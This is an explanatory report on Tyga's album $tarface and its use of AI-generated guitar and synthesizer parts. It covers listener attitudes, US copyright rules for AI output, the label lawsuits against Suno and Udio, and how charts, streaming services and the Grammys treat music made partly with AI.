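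Psychology students at the University of Groningen played people a 90-second AI song with human lyrics and described it as fully human, fully AI or a hybrid. People who thought it was a hybrid appreciated it significantly less than those who thought it was human. *Authorship information and emotional response*, a thesis from the project, found that both AI labels also changed the emotional response. But these are bachelor's theses, and *How original can AI be?* (Horsman, 2025) reports only 80 participants, or about 27 per label. The results suggest that a little AI may be enough to put people off, but they don't show how much it takes.

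Surveys are larger but only record what people say about AI music in general. According to Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026), 44% of American consumers were less interested in music if AI had helped to make it, and 24% were more interested. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the gap between these two groups had widened from 13 to 20 percentage points in a few months of 2025, and that about a third of people were indifferent.

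The survey also covered partial use of AI, and people objected to it less than to wholly AI-generated music. That supports Tyga's view that the distinction matters. However, Michigan Public's examples of partial use are AI lyrics and AI vocals, and Tyga says he used AI for neither. Some people who object to AI vocals might not mind an AI-generated keyboard part.

### Charts, sales and streams

*$tarface* doesn't appear to have been a hit. Nygaard wrote on 13 August that it had not reached the American charts. Press coverage gives no sales or streaming totals, and later reports don't mention a chart position.

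The AI controversy does not explain that first result, because buyers and streamers had passed over the album before Tyga admitted anything and before Millard's review. Billboard counts an album's week from Friday to Thursday, so the opening week of *$tarface* ran from 31 July to 6 August and ended on the day VIBE published the interview. Any chart Nygaard could have checked for the album covered that week.

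Daily stream counts from before and after 6 August and 12 August would help to show whether the bad publicity put people off or made them curious to hear an album that scored 0.0. Tyga's label and the streaming services have those numbers. "Rubberz" reached the Hot 100 while people were accusing Fenix Flexin of using AI, so suspicion alone doesn't keep a song from selling. But unlike *$tarface*, that song was already popular when the argument started.

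## Who owns the parts a machine made

Even an album that few people buy can earn money later if a film uses one of its songs or another rapper samples it. The copyright owner decides whether to allow that and what to charge. In the United States, a guitar solo that an AI music generator made from a typed request probably has no copyright owner. Tyga could sell such a solo as part of *$tarface*, but he probably couldn't stop other people from using it.

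### Two copyrights and a human author

A recorded song normally has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the words and the notes, and initially belongs to the songwriters. The other covers the sound recording, meaning the particular performance on the record, and initially belongs to the performers and producers, who often sign it over to a label. The recording copyright protects only the actual recorded sounds, so another band with a license for the composition can imitate the record as closely as it likes.

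Both copyrights need an author, and American courts have held that the author must be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his program had made by itself. *Thaler Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright* reports that he admitted the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but called that requirement unconstitutional. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and a district court and then an appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) quotes the appeals court's rule that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being." The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place, though the justices could still take up the question in another case.

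Thaler's admission meant that the courts never had to decide how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report. It concluded that AI output can be copyrighted only where "a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). A work doesn't lose protection because AI merely assisted its human author (Sidley, *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*). Pitch correction on a vocal clearly counts as this kind of assistance.

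The U.S. Copyright Office's view is that a text prompt alone isn't enough to make the user an author. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes a demonstration in which the Office had a program make a picture of a cat. The picture followed the prompt, but the program also determined the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and added a human hand that didn't belong there. A prompt for "a 1980s arena-rock guitar solo, A minor, 128 beats per minute" leaves even more open, including which note comes first, how long it lasts and whether the player bends it. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

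Jason Allen is challenging that position in a federal court in Colorado. He entered as many as 600 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial," according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"*, and then touched up the result in Photoshop. The picture won a state art competition, but the Copyright Office refused to register it because Allen wouldn't disclaim the part Midjourney had made. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that his lawyers stress the prize and argue that nobody has accused him of copying another work. The government replied in the U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) that the "machine-made image is not copyrightable."

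Allen's case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. A win for Allen would do less for Tyga, who says he wanted a solo "done ASAP," than for a producer who spends days steering a generator toward a particular solo.

### One song, layer by layer

Suppose a singer writes and sings the words and tune. A producer programs the drums and bass, gets a synthesizer part and an eight-bar guitar solo from text prompts, and adds both to the mix unchanged. This is close to what Tyga describes, although he hasn't said who or what supplied the drums and bass. No court appears to have ruled on a song like this, so the table applies the Copyright Office's rules.

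| Layer | Copyright | In the application | What a stranger can do without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics and sung melody | Yes, in the composition | Claim | Very little, apart from fair use |
| Vocal performance | Yes, in the recording | Claim | Sing in a similar style, but not sample it |
| Programmed drums and bass | Yes in the recording, and in any patterns that are original enough | Claim | Use a common beat, but not sample this one |
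| Generated synthesizer part | Probably none | Disclaim | Play the notes, or copy the sound if it can be isolated |
| Generated guitar solo | Probably none | Disclaim | The same |
| Arrangement and mix | Yes, in the creative choices people made | Claim | Use the generated parts, but not this combination of them |

Under guidance the Office published in March 2023, an applicant states what people created and excludes any AI-generated material unless it is *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter. An eight-bar solo is almost certainly more than that, since a guitarist who wrote and played one could easily register it. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) reports that the Office took the same position against Allen, saying he had to limit his claim to his own contributions.

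Registration is optional, but the owner of an American work normally has to register before suing, and registering early makes much larger damages available. Applicants who knowingly fail to disclose the AI-generated parts risk losing the registration when they need it to sue. After the VIBE interview, Tyga would find it hard to say that he didn't know about those parts. Registrations are public, so an honest one for *$tarface* might show which songs contain generated parts, though applicants can describe the excluded material vaguely.

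The gap in protection could cost Tyga money. Suppose an advertiser wants to use the solo but not the rest of the song. If a guitarist had written the solo, the advertiser would need a license for the composition even to re-record it. If a generator produced it from a text prompt, the advertiser could hire a guitarist to copy it note for note and pay Tyga nothing.

Copying the audio is riskier. On the record, the solo plays over drums and bass, so a sample of those eight bars would include sounds that someone owns. A stranger could try to separate the guitar from the mix but probably couldn't do it cleanly. They would also have to know that the solo was AI-generated, and Tyga hasn't identified any of the parts. His silence protects him in practice even where copyright doesn't, at least until a lawsuit forces somebody to hand over the session files.

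### How editing can change the answer

A producer who trims the solo and adds reverb probably gains no rights in its notes. One who builds a new solo from pieces of twenty generated ones has a better claim. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered an image called "A Single Piece of American Cheese," which its maker created by choosing areas of a picture and having AI regenerate them one after another. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the pieces, not the pieces themselves. By the same reasoning, the producer could object to someone copying the whole assembled solo, but not a single generated phrase from it.

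Humming the line first could help more, because a person then supplies some of the notes. When the artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-made drawing to an image generator, the Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the output. The Office would presumably treat a hummed melody the same way, so the person would own whatever part of the tune survived. With a tool like MusicGen, that might be the outline but not the fast runs.

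A part can also have only one of the two copyrights. If a guitarist learns a generated solo and records it, the recording has copyright because a person performed it, but the notes still don't, except where the guitarist changed them. Anyone else could then play the solo without permission, but not sample the recording. If someone instead runs a real guitarist's solo through Suno's newer stem extraction, which generates a new copy of the part, the notes have copyright because a person wrote them, but the new audio doesn't. Sampling that audio would still require permission because it would also copy the notes.

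When a producer plays an exported MIDI line on a vintage synthesizer, choosing and shaping the sound may be creative enough to give the producer rights in the recording, but the tune remains free for anyone to use. If Tyga's team worked that way, the old equipment he talked about in July would have legal as well as publicity value.

### What a generator's terms can give the user

Companies that run generators often tell users that they own what they make. Under Suno's 2025 terms, free users could use their songs only for noncommercial purposes. Suno assigned its rights in the output to paying subscribers, who could release it commercially, but it stated that it did not promise the output had any copyright. Suno has since struck licensing deals with record companies and released new models, but the terms that matter for a part on *$tarface* are the ones in force when somebody made it. The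 same is true of Treblo's terms, if Tremblay is right that the album's parts came from Treblo.

Neither company's terms can create a copyright. A company can promise not to sue its customer and can transfer any rights it holds, but if the solo has no human author, the company has no copyright to transfer.

Unlike a copyright, which binds everyone, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If another rapper copies the solo from *$tarface*, it won't help Tyga to show that Suno called him the owner, because the other rapper never agreed to Suno's terms. For the same reason, a company that claims to own the songs its free users make can enforce little against outsiders, though it can still close a user's account or sue the user for breach of contract.

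The generator's terms also matter when an artist has a label or distributor. Record contracts usually require the artist to promise that he controls the rights in everything he delivers, and he can't honestly promise exclusive rights in a solo that anyone may copy. Permission to use the solo commercially would at least let him promise that the generator's owner won't object. It wouldn't protect him if the solo resembled an existing song, because that song's owner hasn't agreed to the terms, and under American law not knowing about the song is no defense.

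### Whether developers needed permission to train

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York, accusing both of training their generators on recordings copied without permission. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits training its program on millions of recordings and downloading training audio from YouTube with a tool called YT-DLP.

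Suno's main defense is fair use, the American rule that lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Suno says it used the recordings to learn statistical patterns and make new music, not to resell them. The labels answer that it copied entire recordings to build a product that competes with them. They also argue that large numbers of generated songs dilute the market and leave less money for everyone else, even if none of those songs copies an existing one.

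Suno disputes the argument that AI songs dilute the labels' royalties. Boles (2026) reports in *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* that Suno cites the labels' own deals with streaming services, which it says guarantee minimum payments and keep AI music out of the royalty pool, so AI songs can't reduce what the labels earn. The evidence for this claim is mixed. A Universal executive told investors in March that the company's agreements have "anti-AI dilution provisions" and that it saw no sign of a material loss of revenue. But Apple, which is resisting Suno's demand for testimony about its contracts, says it doesn't currently exclude AI-generated music from its royalty pool.

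Suno also pleads copyright misuse, arguing that the big labels use their catalogs to force platforms to accept broad anti-AI terms. If a court agreed, the labels could be unable to enforce their copyrights until they stopped doing this, even if the training wasn't fair use. The labels also claim that Suno broke the law by bypassing the "rolling cipher" YouTube uses to hinder downloading. Suno could lose on that claim even if the training was fair use.

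On 18 September 2026, Universal and Sony filed another suit against Suno. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that it covers 60,202 recordings, which the judge had not let the labels add to their original case over 560 recordings. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a recording, damages could reach $84 million in the original case and just over $9 billion in the new one. Courts seldom award the maximum, but even a small fraction of $9 billion would be a strong reason to settle.

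Warner had already settled with Suno in November 2025. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) describes the partnership's first result, models trained on music that Warner had licensed. Universal and Sony say Suno found a roundabout way to use unlicensed music in those models too (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The models came out after *$tarface*, so that claim doesn't affect the album.

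| Dispute | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Universal and Sony against Suno, 560 recordings | Continuing, with motions that could decide the case due on 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, 60,202 recordings | Suno has asked the judge to pause it until he rules on fair use in the older case |
| Warner against Suno | Settled in November 2025, with a license |
| Universal against Udio | Settled in 2025 |
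| Warner against Udio | Settled |
| Sony against Udio | Continuing |
| GEMA against Suno, in Germany | GEMA won on 31 July 2026, but the judgment isn't final |

An American ruling on Suno's fair-use defense is unlikely before the second half of 2027, based on the dates in the two Massachusetts cases given in PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) covers the Udio settlements and the labels' proposal that songs must use licensed AI tools to qualify for charts. Sony has filed another suit in New York over thousands more recordings, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The defendant is apparently Udio.

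Other American cases offer only partial guidance. In 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them, though one thought market dilution could defeat the defense in other cases. The music publishers' suit against Anthropic, which trained its Claude models on song lyrics, is a closer parallel. The judge heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

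### The Munich ruling

A German court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026, the day *$tarface* came out, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and publishers. The case was about the compositions of six songs, not the recordings. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) lists the songs, which include Alphaville's "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan," both German synth-pop from 1984 and close to the style Tyga was imitating.

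GEMA gave Suno the title, the lyrics and a description of the style, and entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Some of the results were recognizably the original songs. The court concluded that the models had memorized them, and that storing them on German servers in this form amounted to copying. Suno objected that GEMA had deliberately narrowed its prompts. But Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* points out that the prompts didn't specify melody, harmony or rhythm, so the tunes must have come from the models.

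European law lets companies copy works to analyze them for patterns. The court accepted that this exception could cover converting songs into a form a computer can read, but not a model that keeps the songs and can reproduce them. It also held that Suno couldn't rely on the exception because the company had bypassed YouTube's cipher. The judges also applied American law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use, largely because the models could produce music so similar to the originals. An American judge could rule differently. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that Suno said the ruling rested on a "fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology and that it was considering an appeal. Within two weeks, Suno had announced a license from the German rights company BMG.

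GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls the memorized songs evidence that Suno's system stores "almost complete works." GEMA's tests don't show how often the system copies a song by accident. A producer who asks for an unnamed 1980s guitar solo gives the program no title or lyrics to match, so a near copy is less likely than in those tests. But the ruling shows that a generated part can contain a tune that belongs to someone other than the person who typed the prompt.

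If the solo doesn't resemble any existing composition, a ruling against Suno's training wouldn't by itself make *$tarface* an infringing record, because copyright doesn't cover style. Suno would owe the labels money for its copying. Tyga could still be affected in practice, because labels and others might avoid music made with a tool that a court had found unlawful.

### The people behind the data

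SZA criticizes musicians as well as AI developers. In June 2026 she searched for her name in a database of music used for AI training and found 238 songs. According to Complex's *SZA Calls Out Musicians Who Support 'Disgusting' AI Music*, she wrote that she was certain some were unreleased, and called any musician who supports the technology "disgusting." She wrote this weeks before *$tarface* came out, but Tyga plainly fits her description.

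The search tool was a new one from The Atlantic that covers four large datasets, according to Particle.news' *SZA Says 238 of Her Songs Trained AI Models*. WBLS's *SZA Urges Black Musicians to Reject AI* reports that 238 songs "associated with SZA" appeared in such datasets, which doesn't prove that Suno, or whichever program Tyga used, learned from them. Suno replied that its training data doesn't carry artists' names and that its models aren't designed to reproduce songs, but neither point addresses SZA's complaint that nobody asked her.

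A license might not resolve SZA's concern either. She records for Top Dawg Entertainment and RCA, which belongs to Sony. Depending on her contracts, a company could license her recordings for training without her consent. The developer would then be acting legally, but she would feel the same about it. Musicians are also fighting over who gets the proceeds. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

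Human work can also go into an AI part during production. In August 2026 an anonymous producer sued Ye and two of his companies in a California state court, according to Mealey's' *Music Producer Sues Kanye West For Unpaid AI Work On 2 Albums* (2026). He says Ye's side hired him "on an emergency basis" two days before *Vultures 2* came out in August 2024. According to MusicRadar's *Producer claims Kanye did use AI on Bully*, he says he made at least 13 custom AI voice models, more than 400 vocal generations, and source recordings of his own voice for *Vultures 2*. He says he also worked on several songs for *Bully*, the album Ye had promised would contain no AI.

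The producer says that in nearly two years he got no pay, no written contract and no credit on streaming services. mxdwn reports that he is asking for at least $110,000 for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and violations of laws protecting freelancers. The Fader puts the amount at $220,000. No court has yet tested his allegations.

If the allegations are true, a man spent hours singing and sorting through hundreds of attempts to make the AI vocals on those albums. He presumably sang lines for the models to convert into another voice. That would give him a stronger claim to authorship than someone who only types a prompt, because the result would still contain his performance. His suit, as the press describes it, is about wages and credit rather than copyright. But American freelancers generally keep the rights in their work unless they sign them away, and he says he never had a written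 contract.

If somebody on Tyga's team hummed the guitar solo on *$tarface* into an AI generator or pieced it together from dozens of attempts, that person may own any copyright in the solo, unless a contract gives it to Tyga or his label.

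## How charts, streaming services and awards treat such a record

A label can sell a song even if nobody owns its guitar solo, but whether the song can enter a chart, earn royalties or win an award depends on separate rules. Many of the rules on AI date from 2026. The big record companies proposed chart rules on 29 July, the industry's global trade body adopted them on 30 July, and Tyga released *$tarface* on 31 July.

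If Tyga has described the album accurately, most of these rules allow it. He could still have problems if an AI-generated part is very prominent in a song or came from a generator the record companies haven't licensed.

### What the record companies proposed

Universal, Sony, Warner and eight other companies proposed six conditions for any recording made with generative AI to be eligible for the charts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. The three main conditions are that the AI service is "properly authorised and lawful," that the track is "substantially human made," and that nobody has reason to suspect stream or chart manipulation. The recording must also comply with copyright and other laws, its release must not break the generator's terms, and streaming services must tell listeners about the AI in line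 with any applicable labeling standard.

IFPI (2026), which represents record companies worldwide, applied the conditions to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is working with national groups to extend the conditions to more than 20 other charts, including the French, German and South Korean ones. Neither group includes the main American and British charts.

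A chart has to leave out a recording if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of the conditions, even without proof. Before the VIBE interview, a chart compiler would have had only fans' suspicions about *$tarface*, but afterward it would also have had Tyga's own admission.

The phrase "substantially human made" is vague, and Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* notes that chart compilers may have to work out the details themselves. Two voluntary labels that the industry had announced on 10 July can help them somewhat. In IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), a track counts as "AI-Generated" if AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements." It counts as "AI-Assisted" if people substantially created the recording and performed the lead vocal and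 primary instruments, but AI supplied some expressive elements. Houghton's *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (2026) reports that the AI-Generated label automatically disqualifies a track from the charts.

That label covers more than wholly AI-generated music. The definition used by ARIA, the Australian record industry's trade body, gives a "key instrumental performance generated by AI" as one example. A song that Tyga wrote and sang could therefore count as AI-Generated for chart purposes if AI generated its main instrumental part.

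### Why the choice of generator matters

Suppose two producers add the same eight-bar guitar solo to the same song, one using Udio and the other Suno. Under the condition about authorized services, only one version might qualify.

Udio has deals with Universal, Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin and several others, but not with Sony. Suno has deals with Warner and BMG, but Universal and Sony are still suing it. IFPI's conditions don't specify how many rights holders have to agree before a service is "properly authorised." Neither solo qualifies if every major company must agree, but both might if one is enough. A compiler could also set a standard in between that accepts Udio but not Suno.

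Any part of *$tarface* made with Suno came from a model older than the ones trained on Warner's licensed music, so a chart compiler would have more reason to reject it than to reject a part made in the fall. If the parts came from Treblo, the compiler would have to check Treblo's training data and licenses instead.

Whether a record meets the condition about the generator's terms can depend on the producer's account. Suno's 2025 terms barred free users from commercial use, so a free user who put a Suno-generated solo on a commercial album would break the condition, while a paying subscriber would not.

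Listeners can't hear any of this in the music. The condition is meant to discourage the use of generators that IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, says are "ripping off artists and their music." That is a reasonable aim, and it addresses SZA's complaint better than a rule about how much of a song AI made. But the condition also gives record companies a good deal of power, because they decide which generators to license and so influence which songs can chart. If an AI company refuses their terms, its customers' songs may be unable to chart even if a court later decides that the company didn't need a license.

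The distributor Believe and TuneCore, its service for self-releasing artists, have gone further. Music Business Worldwide reports that in April they announced they were automatically blocking AI tracks made "partly or fully" on unlicensed "pirate studios." A single solo generated on such a studio could apparently keep an independent musician from releasing a song to streaming services through TuneCore. Tyga released *$tarface* with Empire, so TuneCore's policy doesn't affect him.

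### The Australian test

Australia has the most detailed published rules. ARIA (2026) announced on 25 August that wholly AI-generated tracks could no longer enter its charts, but recordings that use AI "in a supporting role" still could. The change took effect with the chart dated 31 August, so it didn't apply to the opening weeks of *$tarface*.

The chart code from ARIA (2026) excludes music that is "not substantially human created," and ARIA uses the July labels to decide what that means. According to its FAQ, a song can qualify if AI "played a few of the non-primary instruments" under a human singer (ARIA, 2026). It can't qualify if AI supplied the lead vocal or a key instrumental performance, even if humans mixed and edited the song.

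A song played by people except for a short generated solo would probably be eligible, unless the solo is its main hook. The synthesizers on *$tarface* are harder to judge than the guitar, because the synthesizer is usually the main instrument in synth-pop. One generated keyboard line among several human ones should be acceptable, but a generated riff that runs through the whole song could make the song ineligible. Tyga's phrase "some '80s synths" could describe either.

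ARIA's rules also consider how a part was made. They treat a recording as AI-assisted if a program turns a human performance into something else, as "voice-to-instrument" tools do. If somebody on Tyga's team hummed the solo and a program converted it to guitar, the song would have a better chance under these rules than if they had typed a request. ARIA ignores minor uses such as AI mastering, AI drum machines, short background samples, and AI-made synthesizer sounds that a person then plays.

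An artist can also replace the AI-generated parts with human performances. ARIA treats the result as a new recording, which can chart on its own merits but without the earlier version's chart history. If Tyga hired a guitarist to play the same solo note for note, the new recording would no longer contain an AI guitar performance.

ARIA assesses albums track by track. If each of the ten songs on *$tarface* got 100,000 streams and three songs were ineligible, the album could still chart, but ARIA would credit it with 700,000 streams instead of a million.

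ARIA has not yet adopted the condition about authorized generators. It says in the FAQ that licensing is still developing and that it will review the question. Yet its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, defended the rules by saying that a chart shouldn't reward "unlicensed AI output." PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* also contradicts the FAQ, reporting that eligible music must come from legal AI services. PBS may have been describing IFPI's conditions, or relying on a broader clause that lets ARIA exclude music if its creation "may breach any law." For now, ARIA wouldn't ordinarily reject a *$tarface* song just because a part came from Suno.

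In May, the Queensland DJ Josh Fawaz reached number 2 on ARIA's chart of Australian singles with a dance cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer." He later changed the credits to disclose AI vocals and drums. Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework* reports that ARIA has since said the track doesn't meet the new requirements, "based on information provided by the artist." The AI vocals would be enough to disqualify it. Tyga says his vocals are human, so ARIA would have to look at the instruments on *$tarface*.

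ARIA's FAQ also addresses Tyga's comparison with Auto-Tune. ARIA accepts that artists have always used technology, but objects when AI produces the primary creative elements. It distinguishes a human using tools from a "performance without a human". This is close to the difference between correcting a singer's voice and replacing a guitarist, although ARIA does tolerate replacing the guitarist if the guitar part is minor enough.

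### Billboard and "Rubberz"

Billboard promised on 25 August that its charts and articles would identify songs that use AI. It didn't say it would exclude them, and it has not adopted a rule like ARIA's. It already uses Deezer's detector to find such songs, and its data supplier, Luminate, is building its own system.

Luminate wouldn't label *$tarface* "AI Generated" if Tyga's account is right. Luminate (2026) applies that label only to tracks created entirely by AI, and has no label for a human song with an AI-generated solo. It also warns that an unlabeled song isn't necessarily human-made, because it hasn't checked its whole database and is starting with heavily streamed music from 2023 or later. In August it had identified thousands of items but wasn't yet showing the labels to users.

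Billboard doesn't appear to have removed "Rubberz" from the Hot 100, even after Fenix Flexin conceded that AI was involved. Under ARIA's rules the song would probably have been ineligible if its lead vocal came from Treblo, but Billboard had no such rule.

Billboard has also kept an AI-linked song off the chart because of a legal dispute. The song was "I Run," a dance track by the British act Haven, which Billboard withheld in November 2025, according to DJRobBlog. A song with even a small AI-generated part could therefore be kept off the chart if another artist took legal action over it. Nobody is known to have taken such action against Tyga.

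A Bloomberg Opinion column in the Miami Herald argued in May that Billboard should exclude AI music, as it has excluded other things before. But when Billboard took Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" off its country chart in 2019, the dispute helped make the song even more popular, and it then spent 19 weeks at number one on the Hot 100. That decision was about genre, though, and people who objected to it in defense of a performer might be less willing to defend an AI program.

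Since *$tarface* doesn't seem to have charted in America anyway, Tyga has had little to lose from any change at Billboard.

### Labels, recommendations and royalties

Wholly AI-generated tracks are a more pressing problem for streaming services than one guitar solo. Deezer said it received nearly 90,000 such tracks a day in June 2026, up from 10,000 in January 2025, and that on peak days they made up more than half of new uploads. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company says that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

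Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to who gets the streams, so fraudulent streams take money from other musicians unless the service excludes them from its calculations, as Deezer does. If AI tracks get 3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, about 2.5% of all streams are fraudulent plays of AI music. Most of the services' rules therefore target wholly AI-generated music, and an album like *$tarface* mostly falls outside them.

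**Spotify** lets artists tell listeners how they used AI in a song through AI Credits. Disclosure is voluntary and goes through the artist's label or distributor, so Tyga could disclose a generated solo but wouldn't have to. Spotify also has a separate "AI Personas" label for profiles of artificial artists. It began to accept these labels in August and planned to show them from mid-September. Spotify leaves music by AI Personas out of its suggested playlists unless a listener asks for it, according to Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*. If the people behind a profile don't declare that the artist is artificial, Spotify can add the label itself, and they can appeal.

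The AI Persona label shouldn't apply to $tarface, because a real man plays the character. The label is for profiles like that of the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose creators distributed AI-generated photos of its members. Since it describes who the artist is rather than how they made the music, a real person could presumably upload wholly AI-generated songs without receiving it.

**Apple Music** asks labels and distributors to tag AI-generated content. MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting* describes four tags, for the track, composition, artwork and music video. The track tag applies when AI generates "a material portion" of the recording. Apple introduced the tags in March and said it would later require them on new deliveries. In August it announced that it would show the disclosures to listeners later in the year, according to Billboard's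 *Apple Music to Add Labels for AI-Generated Music Later This Year* (2026).

Apple's test is probably the most likely to cover a song on *$tarface*. A 15-second solo is about a twelfth of a three-minute song, which someone could reasonably call immaterial, but a listener who remembers the song mainly for its solo might disagree. An AI-generated synthesizer part that plays throughout the song would be easier to call material. Empire delivers the music to Apple, so it would normally have to make that judgment, and it would need to know what Tyga's team had done.

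**Deezer** checks the audio itself, so artists don't have to declare their use of AI. It has tagged wholly AI-generated music since June 2025, when it also said it would exclude those tracks from its recommendations. It removes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, but using a generator for a few synthesizer parts doesn't affect what an artist earns from genuine listeners. The high-resolution service Qobuz announced a similar detection system in February and said it would remove AI tracks that impersonate artists or are used to manipulate streams.

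Tidal has the toughest payment rule. In June it said it would tag tracks it identifies as "fully AI-generated" and stop paying royalties on them. Music Business Worldwide's summary gives no percentage or more exact definition. A song with Tyga's real vocals isn't fully AI-generated in the ordinary sense of the phrase, so it should earn the same as any other song.

Under an all-or-nothing rule like Tidal's, a wholly AI-generated song earns nothing, but the same song with one human harmony added might earn the full rate. A service that relied on an ordinary detector could also stop paying a singer for a song that wasn't fully AI-generated, because these detectors tend to flag a song with a generated backing track even when the voice is real. That risk should be smaller for a song with one generated solo.

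**YouTube** has required uploaders since 2024 to disclose realistic material they made or altered with AI. In 2025 it clarified that channels can't earn advertising money from mass-produced, repetitive videos. Neither policy is aimed at an ordinary pop song with a generated instrument.

### If nobody declares it

Most of these systems rely on honest disclosure. ARIA requires a declaration about generative AI with every release, and its answer to how it will know is "You tell us." If someone raises a credible concern, ARIA asks the rights holder for more information and gives them a chance to respond. If it finds a recording ineligible, it can remove the song from past charts, withdraw gold and platinum awards, and ask for a number-one trophy back. An artist can appeal to a committee and then to ARIA's board.

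The July labels are voluntary. When the industry proposed them, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* reported that it was unclear whether any streaming service would adopt or require them. An artist who expects an AI label to put listeners off, as Tyga apparently did, has an incentive not to disclose the use of AI.

The person declaring whether a song contains AI may not know. Fenix Flexin said he hadn't known what the app was until "Rubberz" was being mixed. If that is true, his distributor would probably not have found out by asking him earlier. A producer can add a generated keyboard line without telling the singer, and the singer's label may then declare in good faith that the song contains no AI. AInauten's *Is this Billboard Hot 100 hit AI slop?* recommends that artists' teams document their prompts, raw stems and models as they work. Such records would also have given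 Tyga stronger evidence than his word to offer on *TMZ Live*.

### The Grammys

*$tarface* could probably compete for a Grammy, though winning votes would be harder. The Recording Academy, which runs the awards, allows AI-assisted music in every category if people remain the primary creators, according to We Rave You's *Recording Academy addresses AI concerns in its new guidelines* (2026). The Academy relies mostly on what entrants disclose and hasn't set a minimum share of human work.

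When the Recording Academy first adopted an AI rule in 2023, it required the human contribution to be "meaningful and more than de minimis" and relevant to the category, so a songwriting award needed human writing and a performance award needed a human performance. Under that rule, Tyga's vocals would support an entry for a pop vocal award, and his lyrics and tunes would support one for a songwriting award. Both would count in an album category. A generated guitar solo wouldn't disqualify the song in any of these categories, but nobody could win an instrumental award for the solo itself.

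The "primary creators" test seems stricter than the 2023 test of "more than de minimis." Someone who sang a chorus over a wholly generated track might have passed the 2023 test but would struggle to pass the newer one. *$tarface* passes both if AI supplied only a few parts, but it might not if Tremblay is right that Treblo made most of the tracks.

| Organization | What its AI rules target | Who identifies the AI | *$tarface*, if Tyga's account is right |
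|---|---|---|---|
| IFPI-run charts | Unauthorized generators and music not "substantially human made" | Mainly artists, labels and distributors | Depends on the generator and how prominent the parts are |
| ARIA | Music that is not substantially human-made | Whoever submits the release | Eligible, except songs with a key AI instrumental |
| Billboard | Nothing excluded for AI use alone | Billboard, with detection tools | Eligible |
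| Spotify | Artificial artist profiles | The artist, or Spotify | Recommended as usual, with optional AI credits |
| Apple Music | Songs with a material AI portion | Labels and distributors | Possibly tagged |
| Deezer | Wholly AI-generated tracks | Deezer | Not tagged |
| Tidal | Wholly AI-generated tracks, which earn no royalties | Tidal | Paid as usual |
| Grammys | Music without enough human creation | Whoever enters it | Eligible |

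### What about the songwriting?

Chart compilers now ask who performed a record but give much less attention to who wrote the song, as Steve Canfield of Song Cage complains in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). The July labels explicitly do not cover AI-written lyrics and compositions. Someone could have a program write an entire song, hire a band and singer to record it, and release it without either label.

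If Tyga's team re-recorded AI-generated demos, as Tremblay suggested artists now do, humans could have performed everything on the recording even though a program wrote the instrumental parts.

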